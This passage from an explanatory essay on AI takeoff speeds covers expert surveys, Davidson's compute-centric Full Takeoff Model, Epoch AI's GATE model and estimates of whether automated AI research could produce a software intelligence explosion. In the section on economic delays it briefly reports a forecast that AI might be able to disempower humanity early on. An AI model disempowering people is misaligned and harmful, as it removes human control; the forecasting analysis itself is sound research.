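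Even so, the July 2026 Metaculus forecast implies a little under a 50% chance that superintelligence arrives within two years of weak AGI, while the survey's median was 10%. Weak AGI is a much lower starting point than the survey's, so if both groups expected the same progress, the Metaculus gap should be longer. The end points also differ, but only a large difference between them could reconcile the two results.

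### The AI Impacts surveys

The research group AI Impacts has asked similar questions in surveys of people who publish in leading AI conferences and journals. Its surveys use HLMI to mean that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, a much higher bar than Müller and Bostrom's. AI Impacts asks how likely it is that machine intelligence will be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years and within thirty years of HLMI. It also asks whether global technological progress will speed up dramatically, for example by a factor of ten, over the same periods.

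The 738 respondents to the 2022 survey gave median estimates of a 60% chance of vastly better machines within thirty years and an 80% chance of a dramatic speed-up in the same period. The median respondent also gave about an even chance that an argument for an intelligence explosion is broadly correct. In that argument, AI systems do nearly all research and development, and the resulting feedback loop makes technological progress more than ten times faster in less than five years.

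These answers are closer to those of the most-cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's survey than to those of the AGI conference participants, as one would expect from a broad sample of researchers. But they are hard to turn into a gap in years. Someone who gives superintelligence a 60% chance within thirty years could expect it after three years or after twenty-five. Offering "two years" and "thirty years" as the options may also influence what respondents consider a short or a long time.

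The 2023 survey of 2,778 respondents produced the two medians that lie 69 years apart, 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues attribute the later date partly to full automation requiring economic deployment as well as technical capability. Deployment would be a good reason for a long delay, but respondents were told to consider feasibility, not adoption. The survey counted labour as fully automated once machines could be built to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than people.

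On that definition, there should be almost no gap. Occupations consist of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can also do every occupation. Full automation might come first, since some tasks aren't part of anyone's job.

The 69-year gap comes largely from how the survey asked the questions. Each respondent got only one of the two. Those who got the automation question considered particular occupations, such as truck driver and surgeon, before estimating when the last occupation would be automated. Thinking about jobs one at a time probably brings to mind obstacles that thinking about "every task" does not. The gap between the medians is also unstable. According to Sarma and colleagues, the date for HLMI had moved 13 years earlier since the 2022 survey and the date for full automation 48 years earlier, so the gap was 104 years in 2022.

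Two descriptions of nearly the same milestone can produce dates 69 years apart, so a ten-month difference between Metaculus medians could easily come from wording. This sensitivity to wording is also a reason to prefer questions that ask for the gap directly. Those questions have framing problems too, but respondents have to think about how one milestone leads to the next.

### Newer panels and interviews

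The largest recent effort is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly collects forecasts from AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes the panel's fourth wave, which dealt with the mechanism behind a short gap. The institute designed its questions to elicit forecasts about whether AI-driven improvements in AI development would lead to an explosion of capabilities. The questions covered AI research and development, company valuations and hiring, and the building of large-scale computing infrastructure.

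The eighth wave of LEAP, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, asked when AGI would arrive. According to Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, LEAP counted a system as AGI if it could outperform the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. The panel answered in April and May 2026, and its median was 2050. A couple of months later, the Metaculus median for general AI was November 2030. LEAP's definition is stricter than Metaculus's about cognitive work in some ways, but it doesn't require a robot. The two medians differ by nearly twenty years, which is many times the 28-month gap between milestones on Metaculus.

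There is some reason to doubt the later date. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared earlier forecasts with the previous eighteen months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. These forecasts were about capabilities, so they don't show directly whether the same people's gap forecasts are too long. The gap forecasts probably are too long if the forecasters underestimated how much AI would help with AI research, because the same help shortens the later stages. There is less reason to think so if they only underestimated how much companies would spend on chips, since spending can't keep rising at the same rate forever.

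For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. They had invited 182, partly by looking for people who had written about self-improving AI, so the sample leans towards those who take the idea seriously. Seventeen described much the same path, in which AI first becomes very good at coding and then gradually takes over AI research. The researchers disagreed about what would happen after AI systems became autonomous developers.

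All but two were willing to discuss an intelligence explosion as the natural consequence of automating AI research, but they disagreed widely about when it would happen and how quickly. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. One company researcher compared the prospect to an event horizon, the boundary of a black hole beyond which an outside observer can see nothing.

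## How do compute-centric simulations turn computing power into a gap?

A compute-centric simulation calculates the gap from three estimates: how much more computing power the later milestone needs, how fast AI developers will acquire it, and how much AI will help them in the meantime. People can dispute each estimate separately, whereas Metaculus forecasters and survey respondents can give a gap without showing how they arrived at it.

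The best-known simulation of this kind is the Full Takeoff Model. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, used it to estimate how long AI will take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to 100%. The median estimate was about three years.

Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* defines cognitive tasks as everything people could do remotely and everything they do with their brains, including a plumber's diagnosis of a leak. It weights each task by what people earned from doing it in 2020. It counts a task as one AI can automate if organisations could profitably hand it to AI within a year of making that a priority and there are enough chips to replace everyone who does it. The report mostly ignores price because renting roughly a human brain's worth of computation already cost only about $10 an hour.

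AI that could automate 20% of these tasks could add about $10 trillion a year to world output. Davidson calls the 20% starting point fairly arbitrary, but a single success such as self-driving cars could account for 5%, and AI that can do 50% may already have transformed the world. On the ladder of milestones, his gap probably starts below AC and ends near TED-AI, though he only requires AI to match a human professional, not a top expert.

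### How much more compute does full automation need?

Davidson's best guess is that training AI to perform every cognitive task would take 10³⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP) with 2020 algorithms. AI that can perform only 20% of those tasks would take less, and the ratio between the two requirements is called the effective FLOP gap. Davidson's estimate builds on Cotra's earlier "biological anchors" framework, which compares AI training with the human brain and with evolution.

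His best guess for the ratio is 10,000, which puts the 20% system at 10³² operations. He considers anything from about 10 to 100 million plausible, because the evidence is weak and conflicting:

| Evidence | Reasoning | Implied ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier language models | GPT-3 used about 300 times the training compute of GPT-2, and crossing the gap might take two more steps of that size | About 100,000 |
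| Language benchmarks | Models seem likely to solve some benchmarks with 10,000 times less compute than others, and jobs vary more than benchmarks | Over 10,000 |
| Human brain size | A brain ten times bigger might add 120 IQ points, and a model ten times bigger needs 10 to 100 times the training compute | 10 to 100 |
| Length of tasks | The hardest tasks might require training on month-long problems instead of ten-second ones | Over 100,000 |
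| Limits of AI in 2023 | A system 300 times larger would probably still fall short of 20% | Under 1 billion |

Another argument for a small ratio is practical. The tasks in a job depend on one another, so reorganising the job to let AI do a fifth of it can be almost as much trouble as handing over the whole job. If so, AI that is good enough to take over a fifth of the job is nearly good enough to take over all of it.

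The brain comparison gives the smallest ratio, but it is the least convincing evidence in the table because it treats intelligence as a single quantity. AI can be far better than people at some tasks while still useless at others. In a companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson points out that most people farmed in 1700, and that people may since have automated over 80% of that era's cognitive work with methods that came nowhere near automating the rest. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer singled out the ratio as the model's most important parameter, and its plausible extremes differ by a factor of ten million.

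### Dividing the distance by the speed

Davidson splits the effective compute in the largest training run into three factors:

effective compute = software efficiency × computation per dollar × dollars spent

When quantities multiply, their continuous growth rates add. A quantity that doubles every D years has a continuous growth rate of 0.69/D a year. Davidson expects investment to rise quickly once investors and governments realise what advanced AI is worth. He calls this moment "wake-up" and places it where AI can automate 6% of tasks. After that, he assumes the following growth, before any help from AI:

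| Quantity | Growth after wake-up | Continuous rate |
|---|---|---|
| Software efficiency | Doubles every 2.2 years | 31% a year |
| Computation per dollar | Doubles every 3 years at first, then faster | 23% a year |
| World spending on AI computation | Doubles every 3 years | 23% a year |
| Share of that computation in the largest training run | Triples each year until it reaches a limit | A one-off factor of about 10 |

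The first three rates add up to 77% a year, which multiplies effective compute by about 2.2 each year. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so this is about a third of an order of magnitude a year. Davidson uses about 0.4, which allows for some acceleration in hardware.

A ratio of 10,000 is four orders of magnitude. The rising share of computation covers one of them. At 0.4 orders of magnitude per year, the other three take 7.5 years, which he rounds to eight.

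If the ratio were only 100, one order of magnitude would be left to cover, and the gap would last 1 / 0.4 = 2.5 years. So halving the distance in orders of magnitude cuts the time by two thirds. Many of the gaps of under a year in his simulations come from a small ratio combined with plenty of room to move existing chips into one training run.

### Why progress needs ever more research

The growth rates for software and hardware come from the idea production function, which economists use to model research in general:

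dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the level of technology, meaning either software efficiency or computation per dollar, and dA/dt is how fast it improves. E is research effort per year. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how well people can work in parallel. Doubling the effort doubles the speed of improvement if λ is 1, but raises it only 1.6 times if λ is 0.7, because people duplicate work or wait for each other. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The formula leaves out a constant that depends only on the units.

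Dividing by A gives the growth rate:

(dA/dt) / A = E^λ / A^β

If β is positive, each successive improvement of the same percentage takes more effort. When λ is 1, A^β is proportional to cumulative effort, so each doubling of cumulative effort doubles A 1/β times. Davidson estimated 1.25 doublings for software and 5 for hardware from historical data, which correspond to β values of 0.8 and 0.2. He expects cumulative software research to grow by 25% a year after wake-up, so software efficiency grows by 1.25 × 25% ≈ 31% a year.

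Without rising investment, progress would slow. Suppose researchers have accumulated ten years of effort at today's level and continue at that level. With a β of 0.8, the next doubling of software efficiency takes 7.4 years and the one after takes 12.9 years.

Extra spending also takes a while to have an effect, because progress depends on cumulative spending. If annual spending on hardware research switched from growing 5% a year to growing 17%, cumulative spending would take about eight years to reach 10% annual growth.

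### How partial automation speeds up research

AI enters the formula through E, the research effort. Davidson divides research into many tasks that depend on each other and combines them with a standard formula from economics:

E = (average of xᵢ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here xᵢ is the amount of work on task i, and ρ (rho) determines how much extra work on one task can make up for a shortage on another. When ρ is negative, a shortage on any task limits total output, and a more negative ρ makes the bottleneck worse. Davidson's best guess is −0.5.

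Suppose AI automates half of the tasks. Human researchers move to the other half, so those tasks get twice as much labour. If AI merely keeps pace on its own half, total effort doubles. If AI does an unlimited amount of work on its half, those tasks contribute nothing to the average, because a huge number to a negative power is close to zero. The total is then

(½ × 2^(−0.5))^(−2) = 8 times the original effort.

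Beyond that point, more copies of the AI add nothing, because the human half of the work is the bottleneck. In general, automating a share f of the tasks multiplies effort by at least 1/(1 − f) and at most 1/(1 − f)³:

| Share of tasks automated | Minimum increase in effort | Maximum increase in effort |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 2 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 8 times |
| 75% | 4 times | 64 times |

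Research also needs equipment, which more thinking by people or AI can't replace. In software research, the scarce equipment is computing power for experiments. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AI researchers with no additional equipment could make hardware research at most about a hundred times faster.

A rough calculation shows what this does to the eight-year gap. Without help from AI, each of the four orders of magnitude takes two years. Let the automated share rise evenly from 20% to 100% along the way, and multiply the speed by the minimum in the table above:

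| Part of the gap | Average share automated | Speed-up | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First factor of ten | 30% | 1.4 | 1.4 years |
| Second | 50% | 2 | 1.0 years |
| Third | 70% | 3.3 | 0.6 years |
| Fourth | 90% | 10 | 0.2 years |
| Whole gap | | | 3.2 years |

The gap shrinks by a factor of 2.5. This shortcut makes the gap too short because it doesn't account for ideas getting harder to find and assumes that spending speeds up as much as research. It also uses the lowest estimate of AI's help, which makes the gap too long. In Davidson's simulations, automation shortens the gap by about the same factor.

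The first factor of ten, when AI helps only a little, takes almost half of the 3.2 years. Errors about early AI assistance therefore affect the estimated gap more than errors about research speed near the end.

### The simulated gap

*Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets out three production functions, one each for goods and services, hardware research, and software research. Each combines capital, labour and effective compute. In every time step, the model calculates how many tasks AI can automate and how much this automation improves the economy, hardware and software, then uses the new totals for the next step. A larger economy also has more to spend on training.

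Davidson's estimate changed as he added these parts:

| Calculation | Gap |
|---|---|
| Rough calculation without AI help | 8 years |
| Full model without AI help, including more bottlenecks | 12 years |
| Full model with AI help, best-guess inputs | 5 years |
| Median when the inputs vary and combinations that contradict the present are excluded | 4 years |
| Median when AI research may also be easier to automate than other work | 3 years |

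The last two rows come from 10,000 simulations with randomly chosen inputs. Davidson redrew the inputs whenever they implied that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research. This removed many draws that combined a low training requirement with a large ratio, so the median ratio fell from 10,000 to about 2,000.

Among simulations in which full automation arrives by 2100, the median gap is 2.9 years, with an 80% range of 0.8 to 12.5 years. The median date for full automation is 2043. The version in *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives a median gap of 3.6 years and a median date of 2045.

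If we count only tasks in AI research, the median gap is longer, at 4.3 years. These tasks are easier to automate, so AI reaches 20% of them earlier and the gap starts while progress is still slow.

In the simulations, software progress accelerates mostly in the last few years before full automation. Ten years before full automation, software efficiency takes a median of 2.9 years to double. Five years before, it still takes 2.4 years, but this falls to 1.2 years with two years left and 0.2 years with one year left. Davidson expects superintelligence less than a year after full automation, but that depends on how fast research goes once AI does all of it.

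### Which inputs change the gap, and which change the date?

Davidson tested which inputs matter by moving each from a conservative to an aggressive value while keeping the others fixed. The training requirement for full automation had the largest effect on the gap, followed by the ratio between the requirements for 100% and 20% automation. The penalty for working in parallel and the returns to software research came next. Smaller effects came from how much easier AI research is to automate than other work, how severe bottlenecks are, and how far longer thinking can replace training.

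The training requirement has an even larger effect on the date. When Davidson lowered its median from 10³⁶ to about 10³¹, the median date for full automation moved from 2043 to 2034, while the median gap fell by only 1.2 years, to 1.7 years.

A larger ratio makes the gap longer but full automation earlier. Suppose full automation still needs 10³⁶ operations, but the ratio is a million instead of 10,000. AI can then automate 20% of tasks with 10³⁰ operations instead of 10³², so it starts helping much sooner, and that help brings full automation forward.

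This helps explain why forecasters can disagree about whether early dates go with short gaps. Uncertainty about how hard full automation is makes the correlation between start date and gap length positive, but uncertainty about the ratio makes it negative. Davidson found a strong link between easy full automation and short gaps, so the correlation in his simulations is probably positive.

But a longer gap brings full automation forward only if the other inputs stay the same. Whatever makes the last tasks hard to automate might also worsen research bottlenecks. The model gives a longer gap and a later date when the ratio is ten million, ρ in research is −1.25 and longer thinking can't replace training.

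Some inputs change the date but have little effect on the gap. The growth rate of investment before wake-up helps determine when AI reaches 20%, but by then the faster growth rates that follow wake-up already apply. Longer thinking is another example. OpenAI found that generating 100 solutions to a maths problem and picking the best helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. Including this option brings full automation forward by about five years in Davidson's best-guess scenario, but it ranks last among his seven most important inputs for the gap.

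### Epoch AI's GATE model

Davidson assumed how fast investment would grow, and he calls these assumptions "hacky". Epoch AI, a research organisation that also programmed his model, tried to improve on them in *GATE* (2025). In GATE, an imaginary planner divides world output between consumption, chips, research and other capital to maximise the long-run benefit to consumers. By default, the planner knows in advance how much automation each investment will bring.

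GATE includes several obstacles to growth. Building computing capacity gets disproportionately expensive if the planner tries to do it quickly, and about 30% of the existing capacity wears out or becomes obsolete each year. Software and hardware efficiency also have upper limits. If S₀ is software efficiency at the start and S_max is its limit, GATE multiplies the growth rate at efficiency S by

(log S_max − log S) / (log S_max − log S₀)

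Halfway to the limit on a log scale, software improves at half the speed that the research effort would otherwise produce.

GATE uses the same idea production function as Davidson, but E measures research spending rather than work on research tasks. AI therefore speeds up research in GATE mainly by making the economy richer, which leaves more money to invest. In Davidson's model, AI also does research tasks directly, which causes much of the shortening of the gap. So GATE isn't a good test of whether AI help shortens the gap by a factor of 2.5.

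GATE also doesn't provide an independent estimate of the distance. Users enter their own training requirement and ratio, and the automated share then rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute. GATE measures the ratio from the point where the automated share starts to rise, whereas Davidson measures it from 20% automation. If the share starts near zero, a ratio of 10,000 in GATE leaves a factor of only about 1,600 between 20% and 100% automation.

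GATE is more informative about investment. According to Epoch AI, spending on computing power could exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times its level when the model came out, and most of the returns would come later. Even on conservative assumptions, the world could build up enough effective compute to automate most tasks. But the model's planner knows the future, so it will invest more boldly than real companies. Epoch AI also warns that the model's quantitative predictions are much less reliable than the general patterns.

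Ryan Greenblatt, who reviewed GATE, thought it was better at modelling how income from AI pays for more chip factories. He found it unclear how the model handles the hardest questions about takeoff, such as how AI gets better at research as its training compute grows. The length of the gap depends heavily on the answers to those questions.

### What newer data did to the date and the gap

AI developers increased their inputs much faster than Davidson expected. In his original settings, effective compute grew about 2.5-fold a year before wake-up. According to later measurements, training compute grew four- to fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency about threefold, so effective compute grew roughly twelvefold. Davidson had deliberately chosen a cautious figure for algorithmic efficiency, a doubling every 2.5 years, although most measurements showed a doubling every one to two years.

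In an early-2025 update of the model, the faster growth rates alone moved the forecast for full automation from 2040 to late 2034. The update also included a guess that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. This guess lowered the training requirement from 10³⁶ to about 2 × 10³² operations. Together, the two changes moved the forecast to late 2028.

With the new settings, full automation came almost twelve years earlier, but the gap shrank only from about four years to two or three, because AI also reached the 20% level earlier, in 2026 instead of about 2036.

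This is some evidence that the gap is steadier than the date, but the update kept the ratio at 10,000 without new evidence that it was right. The new growth rates also matter more for the gap than the simulated result suggests. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, it increases by a factor of 10,000 in 3.7 years even without AI help, compared with eight years in Davidson's rough calculation. The simulated gap was less sensitive to the new rates, probably because he had already assumed faster investment after wake-up.

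METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its historical rate. If research speed is proportional to effort, Davidson's formulas give a rough estimate that AI was doing between 21% and 50% of the research tasks there, so the gap in AI research has probably begun. If AI takes over the remaining tasks in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues expect, this gap will probably be much shorter than the simulated median of 4.3 years.

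### Objections to the model

Nobody has measured how much compute full automation needs, and perhaps no amount would be enough without new methods. The model includes only improvements to existing methods and larger versions of them. Davidson gives about a 6% chance that AI will at some point near human level make a sudden jump worth more than ten years of earlier progress. Partly because of this possibility, his personal forecast has the same median as the simulation, about three years, but a wider 80% range, from 0.3 to 20 years.

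A more basic objection is that we can't rank tasks by the compute they need, because some depend mostly on good data and others on long experience or trust. Even if a ranking exists, the model also needs the distances between tasks, and its code derives the distances below 20% from the ratio above 20%.

This means that if we learn the hardest tasks need 10³⁹ operations instead of 10³⁶, and learn nothing about the tasks AI can do at the 20% level, the model strangely makes the first 5% of tasks more than ten times easier to automate. Wake-up then comes about 2.4 years earlier. If we keep the easier tasks fixed, the gap in this scenario is 11 years instead of 8.6.

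Davidson replies that the percentage of tasks can serve as an arbitrary scale between today's AI and full automation, even if it doesn't match reality well. That is reasonable for exploring scenarios, but the length of the gap then depends on an arbitrary scale.

People will also move into jobs that didn't exist in 2020. Davidson suggests including those new tasks in the training requirement and assuming a stronger bottleneck. But the number of new tasks depends on how long the gap lasts, which the model is supposed to calculate.

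History gives some reason to expect a longer gap. AI took decades to go from amateur level to the best human level in chess, Go and checkers. Davidson replies that those projects had less investment and no help from AI, and that the range of ability among paid professionals is much narrower than the range from beginner to champion. He still considers this a very important subject for further work.

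The model also leaves out several delays. It assumes that new AI is put to work immediately and that developers can apply better algorithms to the largest training run without spending months on a new one. These omissions matter most for the shortest gaps, since one training run could take up much of a gap of a few months. Davidson expects deployment inside AI companies to be fairly quick, because it involves fewer regulators and no customers. But he thinks delays and unmodelled work, such as gathering data, generally make the gap about 30% longer.

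Delays could be much longer in the rest of the economy. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson estimates that, if AI is aligned, the share of economic tasks it actually performs will take about ten years to rise from 20% to more than 95%, while the share it is able to perform will take about three. He also gives a 15% chance that AI will be able to disempower humanity before it adds $3 trillion a year to the world economy, which is equivalent to automating about 6% of cognitive tasks.

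## How fast would progress be once AI does the AI research?

Once AI can do all AI research, doubling the software's efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, who can then improve the software further. The time from SAR to superintelligence depends largely on whether each round of improvement takes less time than the one before. If progress keeps accelerating without additional hardware, it is called a software intelligence explosion.

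### The threshold at r = 1

In Davidson's idea production function, research improves software at the speed

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

where A is software efficiency, E is research effort, λ reflects how well researchers work in parallel and β how quickly ideas get harder to find. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, effort is proportional to software efficiency, so E = kA for some constant k. Substituting kA for E gives

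dA/dt = A^(1−β) × (kA)^λ = cA^(1+ε)

with c = k^λ and ε = λ − β. The returns to research are r = λ/β, so ε = β(r − 1), which is positive only if r is above 1. Dividing by A gives the growth rate:

(dA/dt) / A = cA^ε

Each doubling of software efficiency multiplies this rate by 2^λ, because there are twice as many AI researchers, and divides it by 2^β, because the easier ideas have been used up. If r is above 1, the extra researchers more than make up for the harder ideas, so each doubling takes less time than the last. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer, and if r is exactly 1, software keeps doubling at a constant pace.

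We can also read r as the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Each doubling of cumulative effort takes twice as much research as the one before. If r is 1.25, Davidson's 2023 estimate, the software supports 2^1.25 = 2.4 times as many AI researchers after each doubling, so the next doubling takes less time. If r is 0.8, it supports only 1.7 times as many, so the next doubling takes longer.

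### A formal blow-up after 17 months

*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with r above 1. It takes λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 from a September 2026 working paper by Alan Chan and colleagues, which makes r about 1.39 and ε 0.39. In this example, software efficiency starts out growing at a continuous rate of 0.693/4.5 = 0.154 a month, which would double it every 4.5 months if the rate stayed constant.

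The rate doesn't stay constant. It rises by a factor of 2^0.39 = 1.31 with each doubling, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. The first takes 3.9 months, the next 3.0 and the one after that 2.3. Because the times shrink by a constant factor, infinitely many of them add up to a finite total:

3.94 + 3.01 + 2.30 + … = 3.94 / (1 − 0.763) ≈ 17 months

At that point the formula gives infinite software efficiency, which mathematicians call a blow-up or singularity. If 4.5 months is instead the time the first doubling actually takes, the blow-up comes after 19 months.

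Under the formula, improvement reaches a thousandfold after 15.5 months, and all further improvement happens in the five weeks after that. After thirty doublings, the next one would take under an hour. No company could invent, test and install better algorithms that quickly, and there must be a limit to what a given chip can do. Chan and colleagues therefore treat the blow-up as the point where the model breaks down, not as a prediction.

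Li and colleagues recall that in 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two co-authors fitted the same kind of curve to two thousand years of world population. The curve became infinite on 13 November 2026, which passed last month. A curve can fit a long stretch of history well and still fail before it reaches infinity, because something that hardly mattered earlier, such as falling birth rates, starts to dominate. For AI, the first few doublings are therefore the useful part of the calculation.

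Even those figures depend on more than r. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times faster, but models of research usually assume that it less than doubles the speed. Halving both λ and β leaves r unchanged but halves ε, and the blow-up then comes after 33 months.

### Estimates of r from past research

Researchers usually estimate r from periods when software efficiency and research effort both grew at fairly steady rates. For the growth rate E^λ / A^β to stay constant, λ times the growth of effort has to equal β times the growth of software efficiency. This gives

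r = λ/β = growth rate of software efficiency / growth rate of research effort

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli (2026) uses continuous growth rates of 0.92 a year for efficiency and 0.86 a year for research effort. He bases the second rate on staff numbers at leading AI companies, which have grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 1.07, barely above the threshold.

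The efficiency figure combines four quite different measurements:

| What the researchers measured | Growth rate of efficiency | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Computation needed to run open models that reach a fixed score on graduate-level science questions, inferred from prices | 1.17 a year | 1.36 |
| Computation needed to train language models to a fixed level, 2012 to 2023 | 0.99 a year | 1.15 |
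| Computation needed to reach a fixed accuracy in image recognition | 0.92 a year | 1.07 |
| Gains in language model training that don't depend on the size of the model | 0.09 a year | 0.10 |

Researchers retrained old model designs with and without individual innovations. Most of the efficiency gains they could account for came from changes that help large models much more than small ones. If efficiency gains depend on training ever larger models, a company with a fixed stock of chips might find far fewer gains.

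Tadepalli compares his result with other published estimates. Ege Erdil and colleagues studied computer chess, and Davidson and Thomas Houlden studied computer vision. Ho and Whitfill covered both vision and language models in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). Daniel Eth and Davidson compared efficiency doubling times in several fields with the growth of research inputs.

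| Source | Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Mostly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several | None given | 1–4 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but four of the six ranges extend clearly below it. Using the start speed and β from the 17-month example, the uncertainty in Ho and Whitfill's estimate for vision has these consequences:

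| r | Time to an eightfold gain in efficiency | Time to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.73 | 18 months | 11 years |
| 1 | 14 months | 3.8 years |
| 1.39 | 9 months | 16 months |
| 2.09 | 5 months | 6 months |

The time to an eightfold gain varies with r by a factor of three to four, and the time to a thousandfold gain by a factor of more than twenty. So r matters much more for the gap from SAR to superintelligence if the two are far apart. If they are only a few doublings apart, the initial speed of research matters about as much as r.

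Li and colleagues fitted a lognormal distribution to the same range, which gives a 74% chance that r is above 1. If r is above 1, the median time to the blow-up is about 17 months, but there is a 15% chance that it takes more than five years. The average time is infinite, because values of r barely above 1 produce extremely long waits.

The data behind all these estimates are poor. Ho and Whitfill argue that they are less reliable than most people in the debate realise, and that experiments would be the best way to improve them. Counting papers in one field leaves out ideas borrowed from other fields, and counting a company's own staff leaves out research done elsewhere. Research effort is also getting harder to measure as AI does more of the work. OpenAI reported that by mid-August 2026 its coding agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every human workday, but running time doesn't measure how much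 research the agents contributed.

The historical estimates of r also come from a period when researchers had more computing power every year. If some of the progress came from that extra computing power, the estimates are too high for a world in which only the number of researchers grows.

### Several years of progress in one

Davidson and Houlden turned their estimate of r into a forecast in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They simulated what happens after AI takes over all AI research, while the stock of chips stays constant. They varied three inputs: how much full automation initially speeds up software progress, how large r is at that point, and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. As software approaches those limits, r falls and progress slows.

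They gave about a 60% chance that AI would make more than three years of progress in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would make more than ten. A year of progress here means as much as AI recently gained in a year from hardware and software together. They assumed that half of this gain came from software, so software alone would have to improve at least six times as fast as before, on average, to make three years of progress in one year, and at least twenty times as fast to make ten.

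Suppose software efficiency used to double every eight months. Three years of overall progress is then nine doublings of software efficiency, and ten years is thirty. If full automation makes research eight times faster, doublings initially take one month. With β at 1 and no limits to software, the results are:

| r | Three years of progress | Ten years of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 18 months | 38 years |
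| 1 | 9 months | 2.5 years |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 7 months |

AI could make three years of progress in one year even if r is below 1. If full automation makes research sixteen times faster instead of eight, an r of 0.8 is enough to do it in nine months. For ten years of progress in one year, r almost has to be above 1, and software must still have room to become a billion times more efficient on the same chips. That helps explain why Davidson and Houlden give ten years a much lower probability than three.

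Their percentages come from a simulation, but its inputs are largely judgments. We have no historical example of how much faster research becomes when AI takes it over completely, and nobody knows where the limits of software are.

### Can researchers replace computing power?

Automated researchers need computing power to run experiments as well as to run themselves. More or better researchers can choose experiments more carefully, but they still need to run some. If the number of experiments stays constant, research effort no longer grows in proportion to software efficiency, so the derivation of the threshold at r = 1 fails.

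Economists describe this with the same formula that Davidson used for tasks that depend on each other. If researchers and experiments have equal weight and one becomes unlimited, effort rises by at most a factor of (½)^(1/ρ), where a more negative ρ means a worse bottleneck. If ρ is −0.2, the limit is 2⁵ = 32. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* similarly finds that, at this ρ, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress only about 30 times faster. If ρ is −0.5, Davidson's best guess for bottlenecks between tasks, progress would be only four times faster.

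A thirtyfold speed-up wouldn't last. Once effort reaches its limit, nothing offsets the growing difficulty of finding ideas. With β at 1, the pace halves every time software efficiency doubles, so after five doublings it is roughly what it was before the speed-up. If efficiency doubled every eight months before the speed-up, those five doublings would take about a year. Software would then be about 32 times more efficient, well short of the 512-fold gain that replaces three years of overall progress in the example above.

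One reply is that the ratio of researchers to computing power has already changed by several orders of magnitude. If the two were such poor substitutes, one of them should have become a severe bottleneck by now, yet progress has continued. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the objection, but it is less convincing if researchers mainly need experiments nearly as large as the biggest models. Those models have grown along with the supply of chips, so the number of such experiments a company can run may have changed much less than its total computing power.

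Better software can also reduce the computation that experiments need. If it does this as quickly as it reduces the computation needed to run AI researchers, the numbers of experiments and researchers double together, effort is again proportional to software efficiency, and the threshold at r = 1 still applies. Experiments that aim to reach a fixed level of capability do need less computation as algorithms improve, but some experiments are informative only if they use a fixed share of the company's chips. So a lot depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments.

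The data don't settle this. Tadepalli reports that estimates by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu range from perfect complements, where more researchers are useless without more computing power, to substitutes, where more researchers can largely make up for a shortage of it. Epoch AI, which has itself raised the objection, also said it knew of no good estimate.

The stock of chips won't stay constant forever either. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) also model research in other sectors and the extra income that funds more of it. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and just 5% of the work elsewhere leads to explosive growth within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't change this if tasks are automated fast enough. So if software research runs short of computing power, a gap of months could become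 one of several years, but growth could still accelerate.

### New models need training

Many improvements only help once a company has trained a new model with them. If every new model takes months to train from scratch, AI researchers can't benefit from better training methods any faster than that, however many ideas they have.

Eth and Davidson considered the reply that better software can also make training faster. When training becomes twice as efficient, a company can train an equally capable model in half the time, or a better one in the same time. If it uses part of each gain to train faster, training times shrink as software improves.

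Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the time that one round of improvement takes its generation time. He illustrates how shrinking generation times can lead to a blow-up with a 1985 example by Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research. In the example, AI designs faster computers and runs on them. The first doubling of speed takes two years, the next takes one year because the AI now thinks twice as fast, and the one after that takes six months. The total time is

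2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

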